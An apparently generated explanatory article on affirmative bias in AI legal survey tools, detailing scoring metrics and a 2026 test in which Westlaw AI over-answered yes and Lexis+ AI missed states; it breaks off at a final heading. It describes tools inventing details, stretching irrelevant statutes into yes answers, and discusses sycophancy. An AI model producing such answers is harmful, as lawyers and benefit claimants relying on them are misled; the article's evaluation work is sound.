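# Affirmative bias in AI tools that answer many yes-or-no legal questions

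## Yes-or-no legal questions in bulk, and how the answers are scored

Affirmative bias is a tool's tendency to answer yes to yes-or-no questions regardless of whether yes is correct. A lawyer who asks one question and reads the statute behind the reply will usually catch a wrong yes. The bias is a bigger problem in legal research software that answers a single question separately for every American state, because it can affect all fifty answers at once. The main published evidence comes from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which tested two commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, on state unemployment law.

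### One question, fifty answers

A statutory survey is a table of how each state's law answers the same question. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues use the term a little more broadly in *What Is the Law?*, for any compilation of all the provisions relevant to a question. Companies use surveys to decide where to expand and to check that they comply with each state's rules, and scholars use them to study the law, according to Hunter's Query's *Shortcuts for Creating 50-State Surveys*, a guide from Brigham Young University's law library. Law clerks and new associates often do this work. UC Libraries' *50-State Surveys & Statutory Compilations Research Guide* explains that it takes them so long because they don't know beforehand which phrase each state's code uses. Drunk driving, for example, is "driving while intoxicated" in one state's code and "operating while intoxicated" in another's.

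Governments also need legal surveys. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that about half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months compiling a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. A city can face a similar task within its own code. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) describes a search for every report that San Francisco law requires, which covered about 16 million words and found 528 reports.

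Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, estimates that a survey takes 10 to 20 hours by traditional methods, while Hariri and Ho cite an estimate of three months for a thorough one. Vendors now offer to complete such surveys in minutes. In *Cut Multi-State Legal Research from Weeks to Minutes with Lexis+ AI* (2025), LexisNexis markets the service to in-house lawyers for compliance checks, multi-state contracts and risk assessments.

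A single legal question can need fifty answers because each state makes its own laws. The help page for Thomson Reuters' *AI jurisdictional surveys* tells users not to ask "Which states permit online sports betting?" but to type a yes-or-no question about whether such betting is legal and pick the states from a menu. A "which states" question invites a list, which can leave out a state without comment, while the yes-or-no question requires an answer for each state selected. vLex's rival *50 State Survey* similarly describes running one question across all fifty states and returning a table with a row for each.

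Researchers who test such tools write their questions on the same pattern. Hariri and Ho turned the Labor Department's tables into a test set called LaborBench. For example, they turned a column headed "State Taxes" into a question about whether a claimant can choose to have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefits, with a blank for the name of the state. Some of the tables list only the states that depart from a federal rule. For these, Hariri and Ho marked the listed states "yes" and the others "no". So a "no" in the answer key may mean only that the department's lawyers listed nothing for that state.

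### How a tool produces each answer

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and a language model answers from them. The vendors do not disclose the details of their systems, but Hariri and Ho published those of the systems they built.

They first cut each section of state law into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In most versions of the system, a second model converted the question and every chunk into lists of numbers representing their meaning. The search picked the five chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. The system then added the full sections containing those chunks to the language model's instructions, along with the question for one state, and the model wrote an answer with its reasoning. In a follow-up request, the system asked the model to reduce that answer to true or false.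 Fewer than 20 of more than 20,000 results were neither, so the data include almost no "unclear" answers. The system repeated the whole procedure for each state.

Commercial tools have more room to hedge, and they do so in different ways. In UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), a librarian compared the Westlaw and Lexis tools by asking both for a survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a ground for suing someone. For California, the Lexis tool replied that it had identified no statutes or regulations. The Westlaw tool answered that the statutes do not directly define the claim, then supplied other law that might be relevant, and a hurried reader could take that reply for a yes.

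### Scoring the answers

A hypothetical test has 100 questions. The correct answer is yes for 40 and no for 60. A tool answers yes to 36 of the 40 and to 30 of the 60. Each answer falls into one of four categories, based on the tool's answer and the correct answer.

| | Tool answers yes | Tool answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 36 correct yes | 4 missed yes | 40 |
| Correct answer is no | 30 false positives | 30 correct no | 60 |
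| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts. The formulas below are standard, and *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives them in full. The paper also uses the names "sensitivity" for recall and "prevalence" for the base rate.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all questions whose correct answer is yes | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
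| Yes rate | Share of all questions to which the tool answers yes | 66 ÷ 100 = 66% |
| Recall | Of the questions whose correct answer is yes, the share the tool answers yes | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% |
| Specificity | Of the questions whose correct answer is no, the share the tool answers no | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Precision | Of the tool's yes answers, the share that are correct | 36 ÷ 66 ≈ 55% |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (36 + 30) ÷ 100 = 66% |
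| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × correct yes ÷ (2 × correct yes + false positives + missed yes) | 72 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (90% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 70% |

Accuracy and the yes rate are both 66% here because the tool happens to have as many false positives as correct no answers. The important figure is the gap between the yes rate and the base rate, which is 26 points in this case. This gap always equals the false positives minus the missed yeses, as a share of all questions (30 minus 4, out of 100).

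The F1 score needs the most careful interpretation. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does, so a tool cannot make up for very low precision with perfect recall. But the formula leaves out correct no answers. Suppose the test had 60 more questions whose correct answer is no, and the tool got them all right. Its specificity would rise from 50% to 75% and its accuracy from 66% to about 79%, but its F1 score would stay at 0.68. This makes F1 an odd choice for detecting too many yes answers, though legal AI research reports it routinely.

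Several of these measures also change with the mix of questions, even when the tool stays the same. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity weighted by the base rate (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%), which is why *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes it as strictly tied to the make-up of one data set. Precision can change much more. When Baygin and colleagues held recall and specificity fixed and lowered the base rate from one half to one in a thousand, precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008. F1 also changes with the base rate, but recall, specificity and balanced accuracy do not.

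### Telling the bias apart from other faults

A tool can be wrong a third of the time without favoring yes or no. A second tool could answer the same 100 questions and also make 34 mistakes, but with 17 false positives and 17 missed yeses. Its accuracy would be 66%, like the first tool's, and its yes rate would be 40%, the same as the base rate.

The distinction is less clear than this pair suggests, because guessing can also produce too many yeses. A tool that tossed a coin for every answer would return about 50 yeses when the correct number is 40, even though it has no preference for yes. But coin-tossing is very unlikely to push the yes rate well above half, so the first tool's 66% needs another explanation.

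Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers decide whether a faint signal is present, offers a way to pull the two apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models. Sensitivity is how well a model tells yes cases from no cases. The criterion is how much evidence it takes before the model answers yes. With *H* for recall, *FA* for the share of no questions that wrongly get a yes, and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, the formulas are

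sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

criterion = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

A negative criterion means that a tool leans towards yes. The first invented tool has *H* = 0.9 and *FA* = 0.5, which gives a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. If its recall and specificity are swapped, so that it catches only half the yeses but gets 90% of the noes right, the sensitivity is still 1.28 but the criterion becomes +0.64. Balanced accuracy is 70% in both cases, so it doesn't show which way a tool leans. Dong and colleagues point to a real pair like this, on a test of whether models call outside software at the right times. Two small models scored 0.65 and 0.64 in balanced accuracy, but one rarely called the software and the other called it on most examples.

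Invented citations are a separate, better-known fault. Afane and colleagues count more than four hundred court cases worldwide in which AI tools, mostly general-purpose chatbots rather than legal research products, had fabricated citations or statutes. A tool can also wrongly answer yes without fabricating anything, by citing a real statute and quoting it correctly but misstating what it does. A lawyer who checks only that the cited section exists will not catch this error. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of AI on judicial work, classifies the two faults separately. Its "hallucination" category covers provisions that do not exist, and its "statutory misapplication" category covers real provisions that are irrelevant or whose conditions the facts do not meet.

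Affirmative bias is hardest to distinguish from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Sycophancy does occur in legal settings. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated client consultations, lists among its failure types a model that follows a dependent client's preferred direction and looks for legal support for it instead of testing the claim. But a model can be sycophantic only when the prompt suggests what the user believes. *TriBench-Ko* detects sycophancy by giving a model the same item twice, once neutrally and once with a leading instruction, and checking whether the answer changes. A survey question that asks in identical words whether sports betting is legal in Utah and in Nevada gives no hint that the user expects a yes for either state.

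*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows how to separate deference to the user from a habit of answering yes. Parikh asked 106 models about choices between two options, such as names for a cat, asking one yes-or-no question about each option. A model that favors the word "yes" affirms both, so a constant preference for the word cancels out when the two answers are compared. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters removed much of the older models' apparent agreement with a user who added "right?" to the question, so part of what looked like deference in those models was a habit of answering yes.

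Affirmative bias is closely related to what survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), quoting the psychologist Jon Krosnick, defines this as a tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, "regardless of its content". Acquiescence bias is a tendency of the respondent, whereas affirmative bias, as used here, describes the output of a whole tool. The surplus of yes answers could come from the search step, the language model or the way the two work together.

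### What each kind of mistake costs

A lawyer can catch a wrong yes more easily than a wrong no. A wrong yes usually comes with a citation, so anyone who reads the statute can see that it does not fit, whereas a wrong no gives no citation to check. When Afane and colleagues audited STARA, a research tool from their own university, they could trace its false positives to the sections it had cited, but for its misses it had retrieved no relevant provision.

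A tool that leans towards yes can therefore be defended. In the invented example, a lawyer who reads the law behind all 66 yes answers will reject 30, keep 36, and miss only four states where the answer is yes. That may be acceptable if missing a state is the worst outcome. But it depends on somebody reading all 66, and these products are sold on the promise that a survey takes minutes. If the table goes straight into a compliance memo, nearly half of its yes answers will be false.

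For someone claiming unemployment benefits, the harm from a wrong answer depends on the question. One such question is whether a state forgives an overpayment caused by the agency's own mistake. Utah's code bars the agency from recovering its legal fees in that situation, but the claimant still has to return the money, so a wrong yes could lead someone to spend money they owe. People also make the opposite mistake of wrongly answering no. The Labor Department's table listed financial hardship as California's only ground for a waiver, but the state's code also excuses a claimant who was not at fault if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". A claimant who relied on the table might repay a debt that the law would have cancelled.

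On other questions, a wrong yes can hurt the claimant. Some states can legally deduct old food-stamp debts from unemployment payments, and others can't. If a tool wrongly says that a state has this power, the claimant's weekly payment could shrink, whereas a wrong no leaves the payment intact and the agency has to collect the debt some other way.

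## The 2026 test of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on unemployment law

The questions about food-stamp debts and forgiven overpayments both come from a test that Afane and three colleagues at Stanford presented at a symposium on computer science and law in March 2026. They asked the AI survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis more than 1,600 true-or-false questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw AI answered yes much too often, while Lexis+ AI answered no too often and missed most of the questions whose correct answer was yes.

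### From Labor Department tables to true-or-false questions

The questions come from LaborBench, which Hariri and Ho built from the 2023 edition of the Labor Department's comparison of state laws. That edition has 86 tables in eight chapters. Most tables have a row for each state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Hariri and Ho turned the tables into about 3,700 questions with answers and attached some context to each question, usually the text printed just before the table.

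Many of those answers are numbers or text. To get more yes-or-no questions, Hariri and Ho wrote a supplement of 1,272 from 20 of the tables. For each table, they typically asked whether a state has express statutory language on the subject. The department's first table, for example, lists only the states that depart from the federal "20 weeks/$1,500" rule on who counts as an employer. Alaska covers an employer whenever it employs anyone, and California does so once payroll passes $100. If the question is whether a state's definition differs from the federal one, the answer is yes for Alaska and California and no for Alabama, which the table leaves out.

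When a table sorts states into categories, each category can become a yes-or-no question. One question in the 2026 test is whether a state calculates weekly benefits from several quarters' wages. For a state that uses only the claimant's highest-earning quarter, the correct answer is no, even though the state's code has detailed rules for calculating benefits. Questions like this are hard for a tool that answers yes whenever it finds a law on the right subject.

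Afane and colleagues used 1,647 true-or-false questions of 40 types. Forty types across fifty states would make 2,000 questions, so some types did not cover every state. Michigan, for example, had only 31 questions. The answer key has no citations because the department doesn't publish the legal authority behind its tables, so anyone checking a disputed answer has to find the statute.

### The systems and their scores

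The test used Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and Protégé, the assistant in Lexis+ AI. In December 2024 the Westlaw tool covered statutes and regulations but not yet case law, according to CRIV Blog's *AALL CRIV Thomson Reuters Semiannual Call* (2024), a law librarians' account of a company briefing. Protégé can survey up to three chosen states or all of them, and Afane and colleagues used the all-states mode for their main test.

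The test compared both products with STARA, the Stanford research tool. Some of the researchers who ran the test had built STARA, so the comparison was not independent. For this test, they also gave STARA keyword filters tailored to each batch of five questions. STARA took about 3.3 hours to survey all fifty states on one question, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once, while the commercial products take minutes.

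| System | Recall | Precision | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to every question | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |
| Earlier RAG systems | 81% | 57% | 0.67 | 66% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% | 0.64 | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% | 0.41 | 64% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% | 0.81 | 83% |
| STARA, corrected | 89% | 94% | 0.91 | 92% |

Afane and colleagues label the table's second row as the best RAG model from Hariri and Ho's study, but its figures match the average of the RAG systems there. The best combination in that study, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writing the answers, reached 72% accuracy, so the commercial products trailed it by more than the table suggests. The last row gives STARA credit for provisions that the Labor Department's lawyers had missed. Afane and colleagues rechecked all of STARA's apparent false positives but only a sample of the other tools', so the fair comparison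 is between those tools and STARA's uncorrected row.

Westlaw AI answered yes to 91% of the questions whose correct answer was yes, but half of its yes answers were wrong. It gave 596 false positives, compared with 181 for STARA and 97 for Lexis+ AI. About seven in ten of Lexis+ AI's yes answers were right, but it found only 29% of the correct yes answers. Its accuracy was still six points higher than Westlaw AI's, but accuracy alone doesn't show that Westlaw AI answered yes too often and Lexis+ AI too rarely.

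Two of the 40 question types show the difference state by state. One is whether a state has an alternative base period, a second way of counting wages for claimants who earned too little in the usual twelve months. The other is whether employers can make voluntary payments into the unemployment fund to lower their tax rate. The department lists 38 states with an alternative base period and 28 that allow voluntary payments.

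| System | Alternative base period: states on the list (of 38) | Alternative base period: states not on the list | Voluntary payments: states on the list (of 28) | Voluntary payments: states not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 37 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Lexis+ AI | 15 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| STARA | 35 | 2 | 24 | 1 |

On voluntary payments, Westlaw AI and STARA found the same number of listed states. Westlaw AI also answered yes for 16 extra states, and Afane and colleagues confirmed that it was wrong about all of them. On the alternative base period, Westlaw AI found two more listed states than STARA but produced ten more apparent false positives.

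Lexis+ AI's low recall is partly a result of how omissions were scored. For the question about deducting food-stamp debts, its all-states survey returned a short list of states, and Afane and colleagues marked Alabama and Alaska as "false" because neither was on it. Alabama law does allow the deduction, so the omission counted as a wrong "no", although Lexis+ AI had not said that Alabama disallows it. "Which states" questions have the same weakness, but here the tool had received a yes-or-no question. The omission is still a failure for a lawyer, but it is not good evidence that the underlying language model tends to answer no.

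Scoring prose answers as true or false also took some judgment. The printed Lexis+ AI answer lists three states, and Afane and colleagues count all three as correct. But the New Hampshire entry states that the statute "does not explicitly address SNAP overissuances" (SNAP is the current name for food stamps). Westlaw AI's answers were easier to score because the prompts told it to reply with TRUE or FALSE, and the printed answers begin that way.

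### The 24-question test of query modes

Afane and colleagues also ran a smaller test of whether the products' answers changed with the number of states in the query. It covered three groups that a state may exclude from unemployment insurance: elected officials, members of the National Guard, and people in policymaking or advisory posts. The test had 24 questions, and the published percentages imply eight states for each exclusion. The researchers queried all the states at once in one mode and three at a time in the other.

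Westlaw AI answered True to all 24 questions in both modes, and seven of those answers were wrong.

Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its 24 answers when the query narrowed from all states to three. It changed seven of its eight answers on the National Guard but only one, for Nevada, on elected officials. Eight of the 12 changes went from False to True, which fits the idea that the all-states survey tends to leave states out. Accuracy on these questions rose from 66% to 83%. Since each change either fixed a mistake or made one, eight changes corrected answers and four introduced errors. Afane and colleagues had found in their initial evaluations that the two modes sometimes gave different answers but had similar accuracy overall.

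Both results are easy to overinterpret. For Lexis+ AI, some of the 12 changes may be ordinary variation unrelated to the number of states. Language models can answer differently from one run to the next, and Afane and colleagues don't report a control in which they asked the same question twice in the same mode.

The test of Westlaw AI varied only the query mode. The wording stayed the same, so the tool never had to answer a question and its opposite. If it had also said yes when asked whether each state *covers* elected officials, there would be little doubt that it leaned towards yes whatever the law was. Without that evidence, other explanations are possible. Most of the 24 correct answers were yes, and a tool that assumed every state follows the common rule would have given the same 24 answers. That tool would be overgeneralizing about this part of the law, which is a real fault but a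 different one from a bias towards yes.

The agreement between modes also doesn't count as a second piece of evidence, because Westlaw's tool may handle each state separately however many the user selects, as the research systems did. If so, changing the mode wouldn't change anything that affects the answer, and the 48 answers would be 24 answers collected twice. Thomson Reuters hasn't disclosed enough about the tool to establish whether it works this way.

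The main evidence that Westlaw AI answers yes too often is therefore the 596 false positives in the full test, and the 24 questions are a vivid example.

### How far the prompts were to blame

Westlaw AI accepted at most 300 characters per query and Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000, so Westlaw AI received a shortened version of the context for each question, while Lexis+ AI and STARA received all of it. For a question about farm workers, Lexis+ AI and STARA received over 1,500 characters explaining what counts as a farm and as agricultural labor, along with the federal thresholds. Westlaw AI received the federal thresholds and an instruction to answer TRUE only if the state's thresholds differed.

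Afane and colleagues consider the 300-character limit a fundamental disadvantage on complex questions. It probably reduced Westlaw AI's accuracy somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the surplus of wrong yeses. The food-stamp question easily fits within the limit, and Westlaw AI still gave 20 wrong yeses on it. The farm-worker prompt was also short, but it included instructions on when to answer FALSE.

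The style of the prompts may matter as much as their length. Thomson Reuters offers a version of this tool in CoCounsel, its AI assistant, and tells users of that version not to write a query "in the style of a prompt, command, or instruction". It also advises them to leave out background facts and use words they would expect to find in a statute. The test's Westlaw prompts open with background or with an order to return TRUE or FALSE. If the tool searches on the whole query, those extra words could make it retrieve the wrong law. A lawyer following the advice would have typed only the question in the middle of the prompt. Nobody has published a comparison of the two styles.

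One of the printed prompts looks like a mistake. Afane and colleagues write that the questions were identical across all systems. But in their appendix's example for alcohol and drugs, the prompt for STARA and Lexis+ AI asks whether a state's unemployment law deals specifically with alcohol, illegal drugs and testing for them, while the Westlaw prompt asks whether a state looks at employers other than the last one when it disqualifies someone for gross misconduct. This may be an error in the table. If Westlaw AI did receive that prompt and its answers were graded against the alcohol key, its score on that question type is invalid. That would affect one question type out of 40, too few to account for 596 false positives.

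The character limit also kept some complex questions from being tested on Westlaw AI. Afane and colleagues don't say how many, but Westlaw AI's precision, recall, accuracy and false positives are consistent only if it answered between about 1,530 and 1,590 questions, which would leave about 60 to 120 untested. This estimate is rough because it relies on rounded figures. If the untested questions were the hardest ones, leaving them out raised Westlaw AI's score.

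Because Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI are closed products, Afane and colleagues could not tell whether a wrong answer came from a gap in coverage or a bad search. They also tested only unemployment law, where the states work from a shared federal model and have very similar codes. A survey tool might do better in a field where a state either has a law on the subject or has nothing like it.

### The products since the test

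Afane and colleagues don't give the dates of their queries. Thomson Reuters' *Deeper Integration of CoCounsel 2.0 in Westlaw and Practical Law* (2024) announced AI Jurisdictional Surveys in October 2024, and the results appeared in March 2026, so the test took place between those dates, most likely in 2025.

Both companies have changed their products since then. Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel Legal on software from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and opened it to American customers in June 2026, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026). By September, Thomson Reuters (2026) described the new version as launched. It isn't clear whether the survey tool also changed. LexisNexis has a new survey feature, Protégé Ask, which suggests refinements to the question before it starts and returns an interactive table. As of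 March 2026, it was open only to law faculty.

Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on the current products. The closest comparison, by UNC Law Library in April 2026, used a single prompt about emotional distress and had no answer key. The new Lexis feature reported "no statutes or regulations identified" for most states. Westlaw's tool returned results for more of them, though its Minnesota answer began with an assumption about what the user was looking for. The Stanford test showed the same contrast, but one broad prompt is weak evidence, and Westlaw's tool had no entry for Mississippi.

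The 2026 scores describe two products at one point in time. The models behind such tools have improved a great deal since 2025, so a new test could give quite different scores.

### What the companies say

LexisNexis promises that its fifty-state surveys will be fast and complete, with summaries and clickable citations. For Westlaw, Afane and colleagues quote promises that users can save "hours or even days" and will know they have found everything on their topic. Those lines match Thomson Reuters' *50 State Surveys* page, which advertises a different product, a library of more than 580 ready-made statutory surveys updated once a year. The page doesn't mention AI, so the contrast between marketing and performance is weaker for Westlaw than it looks.

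Neither company appears to have responded publicly to the 2026 test. Thomson Reuters responded to an earlier Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?*, which covered AI tools for general legal research. The first version of that study tested Ask Practical Law AI, a tool for finding the company's own practice guides. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the executive Emily Colbert objected that the tool was not designed for researching statutes and cases, and said that tests should use "realistic, real-world queries".

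The researchers then tested AI-Assisted Research, the Westlaw product that Colbert had recommended. They found it accurate 42% of the time, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied that Thomson Reuters had measured about 90% accuracy in its own tests, "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

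Neither reply concerns the survey tool, but Dahn's argument partly applies to it. If customers mostly ask about laws that exist, a tool that leans towards yes will do well in the company's tests and badly on a benchmark where the correct answer is often no. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions behind the 90% figure, so outsiders can't check how many should have been answered no.

The complaint about unrealistic questions is harder to make against LaborBench, because the Labor Department's lawyers answer these questions for every state, and survey tools are supposed to speed up that work. Thomson Reuters could more reasonably object to the prompts' character limit and TRUE-or-FALSE commands.

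### A second benchmark with a different weakness

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), a benchmark of legal research tools, also found weak performance on fifty-state surveys. Vals AI put 200 questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower than on the rest.

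Only one of the 200 questions was a fifty-state survey, and everyone struggled with it for different reasons. Counsel Stack timed out. Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source and did not look for each state's own law. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but cited weak sources. None of these failures involved too many yes answers. The errors were similar on a published sample question about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer is three, and the legal AI products either found no such laws or missed some of the three.

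These results neither support nor contradict the finding about Westlaw AI, because an open question like "how many states" doesn't require a yes-or-no answer for each state. Vals AI also used plain prompts and said that a specialist workflow built to search all fifty states "should yield a much better result". Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI offer that kind of workflow, but they still did poorly on LaborBench when using it.

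Vals AI could not test that expectation on the market leaders. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all of them were missing from the report. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Some vendors had signed up for the legal research part of its first study, then chose to stay out when legal research became a separate study.

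## How related but irrelevant law becomes a yes

When Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes, it usually gave citations. In the cases that Afane and colleagues traced, the cited law was nearly always real and on the right subject but did not contain the rule in question. Searching for similar text makes this mistake likely, because every state's code contains something similar to the question.

### Why the search always finds something

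Hariri and Ho built research systems that are the best available guide to the vendors' undisclosed ones. In their systems, the language model answered from the five passages that the search ranked as the best matches. The search returns the five closest passages even when a state has no rule on the subject, and the model receives them in the same format as five perfect matches.

Near matches are especially common in unemployment law because the states follow a shared federal model. Every state's code sets a base period, a tax rate for employers and a way to recover benefits paid by mistake. When asked about an unusual variation on one of these rules, a tool will retrieve the ordinary rule in states that lack the variation.

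The search can rarely find a passage showing that a rule does not exist. Legislatures sometimes write express prohibitions, but they don't list every power they have chosen not to grant. A lawyer can conclude that a power is missing only after checking everywhere it might appear, and five sections are too few for that.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance outside law. They gave nine models both answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Letting the models search Wikipedia raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

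The retrieved documents help explain the fall. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents gave any sign that the question had no answer. The models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time when a search returned only documents of that kind, but 16% to 20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. The questions behind those two results may differ in other ways, and declining to answer is not the same as answering no. Still, the models' responses clearly tended to follow whatever the search returned. Adding artificial documents that described the problem with each question helped only a little, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

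Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing information as a no. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about a company's fundraising. The retrieved text covered the right year but didn't mention fundraising, and the model assumed that there had been none. In a statutory survey, the retrieved text rarely omits the subject so completely.

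### Alaska and food-stamp debts

Westlaw AI answered TRUE when asked whether Alaska law allows food-stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits, and it cited four provisions. Alaska has no law that allows the deduction.

| Provision | What it covers | How Westlaw AI's answer used it |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska Statutes § 23.20.401 | Deductions from unemployment benefits for child support | As proof that the state can make deductions when a law or agreement authorizes them |
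| Alaska Statutes § 23.20.085 | Arrangements with other states and federal agencies for paying unemployment benefits | As support for coordinating food-stamp deductions, if the agencies agree |
| Alaska Statutes § 23.20.390 | Recovery of unemployment benefits paid by mistake | As support for recovering food-stamp debts in the same way |
| Alaska Administrative Code, title 7, § 46.021 | Collection of food-stamp debts within the food-stamp program | As consistent with a federal policy that permits the deduction |

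Each provision matches part of the question. The first allows deductions from unemployment benefits but for a different debt, while the last covers the debt in question but doesn't allow deductions from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI combined these parts into a power that no provision grants. In Alabama, by contrast, a single section requires the state to "deduct and withhold from any unemployment compensation" what a claimant owes for food stamps.

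The first statute is about child support, and Westlaw AI's answer even included that fact. A lawyer might take that statute as evidence against the power, since it suggests that Alaska's legislature writes an express rule when it wants a deduction.

Westlaw AI's answer also said that Alaska can make the deduction if its unemployment and food-stamp agencies agree to it. Lexis+ AI's answer to the same question opened with almost the same condition but presented it as a summary of federal law. Both tools probably took the condition from the background text in their queries. If so, Westlaw AI presented a federal permission, which a state may or may not use, as a finding about Alaska.

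Alaska was typical of the 20 states that Westlaw AI got wrong on this question. Elsewhere, Afane and colleagues found the same misreadings of provisions on child-support deductions, the recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits and arrangements between states. Westlaw AI's correct answer for Alabama also cited irrelevant provisions, so a lawyer can't identify the wrong yeses just by looking for irrelevant citations.

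### Other ways to misread a statute

Afane and colleagues checked only a sample of Westlaw AI's errors, so their examples show the kinds of error it makes but not how often each occurs.

Some errors come from confusing two related concepts. An alternative base period, the second way of counting wages for low earners, typically uses the most recent four quarters. An extended base period counts earlier wages for people who could not work, usually because of an injury. Kentucky's statute provides only an extended base period and calls it that. Westlaw AI used the same term but still answered that Kentucky has an alternative base period. The published counts imply that Westlaw AI answered yes for every state except South Dakota, which the Labor Department lists as having an alternative base period. Its answers therefore did not help distinguish states that have the rule from those that don't.

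In other errors, the tool confuses a rule about who qualifies for benefits with a rule about how much they get. To qualify in Iowa, a claimant's total wages must be at least 1.25 times their wages in their highest-earning quarter. Asked whether Iowa calculates weekly benefits from several quarters' wages, Westlaw AI cited this test and concluded that the state uses a multi-quarter method "for calculating eligibility", although the question was about benefit amounts. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake about New Hampshire, where claimants must have earnings in at least two quarters to qualify.

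In a third group of errors, the tools use a word such as "suggests" or "indicates" to draw a conclusion that the cited law doesn't support. When asked about employers' voluntary contributions in Utah, Westlaw AI cited a regulation on what happens to the tax rate when one business buys another. It then stated that this regulation, which doesn't mention voluntary contributions, "indicates that voluntary contributions can influence the rate calculation".

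Westlaw AI's answers also included invented details. It said that Tennessee employers can make voluntary contributions within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that the state normally won't refund them. The section it cited exists but contains none of this. For Virginia, it said that the statutes do not mention "this 120-day deadline" but still answered yes, based on "general practice". The 120-day figure appears in both answers, so it may have come from the query or from federal law.

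In an earlier test, Surani and colleagues asked the same Westlaw tool to list every federal crime in the US Code, a task far from the yes-or-no surveys it is designed for. It cited 121 provisions that do not exist. It also found only about 7% of the known crimes, so the tool does not return too much in every setting.

### What adding a search step did to older models

If related law were the main source of wrong yeses, models should give more of them when a search step supplies that law. Hariri and Ho tested models from 2024, now far out of date, with and without a search step. On average, search raised recall from 0.515 to 0.806 but precision only from 0.452 to 0.567. They concluded that search helped the models find relevant rules much more than it helped them determine whether those rules fit the question.

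The models behind these averages differ widely. The table covers the three that Hariri and Ho tested both ways, with their most accurate search method. The last two columns are derived from their figures for accuracy, precision and recall, and Hariri and Ho don't report them directly.

| Model | Recall without search | Recall with search | Wrong yeses on "no" questions, without search | Wrong yeses on "no" questions, with search |
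|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 90% | 67% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 57% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 67% | 11% | 25% |

Only Gemini 1.5 Flash fits the prediction. Without search it answered no to almost everything, and with search it gave many more yeses, both right and wrong. The other two models gave fewer wrong yeses with search. They already answered yes too often from memory, and reading the law only partly corrected this. Related law therefore better explains where a wrong yes gets its citations and reasoning than why a tool favors yes.

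Hariri and Ho also asked the models to reason step by step and to cite the most relevant of the retrieved sections, or none. This barely changed the scores. Average precision rose from 0.567 to 0.582, and recall fell from 0.806 to 0.794.

A hand check of 30 answers suggests why it helped so little. The search had found the right section in 93% of cases, but the models cited it in only 73%. Even when they cited it, about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that many errors came from misreading the law rather than failing to find it.

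In almost a fifth of cases in the experiment, the models judged none of the five sections relevant. Recall in those cases was only 0.12, so the models nearly always answered no, even when the correct answer was yes. This was partly because the prompt instructed them to infer "false" when no citation seemed relevant. Still, a no depended heavily on the search finding nothing that looked relevant, even though the search ranks passages by how relevant they look.

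### What newer models do

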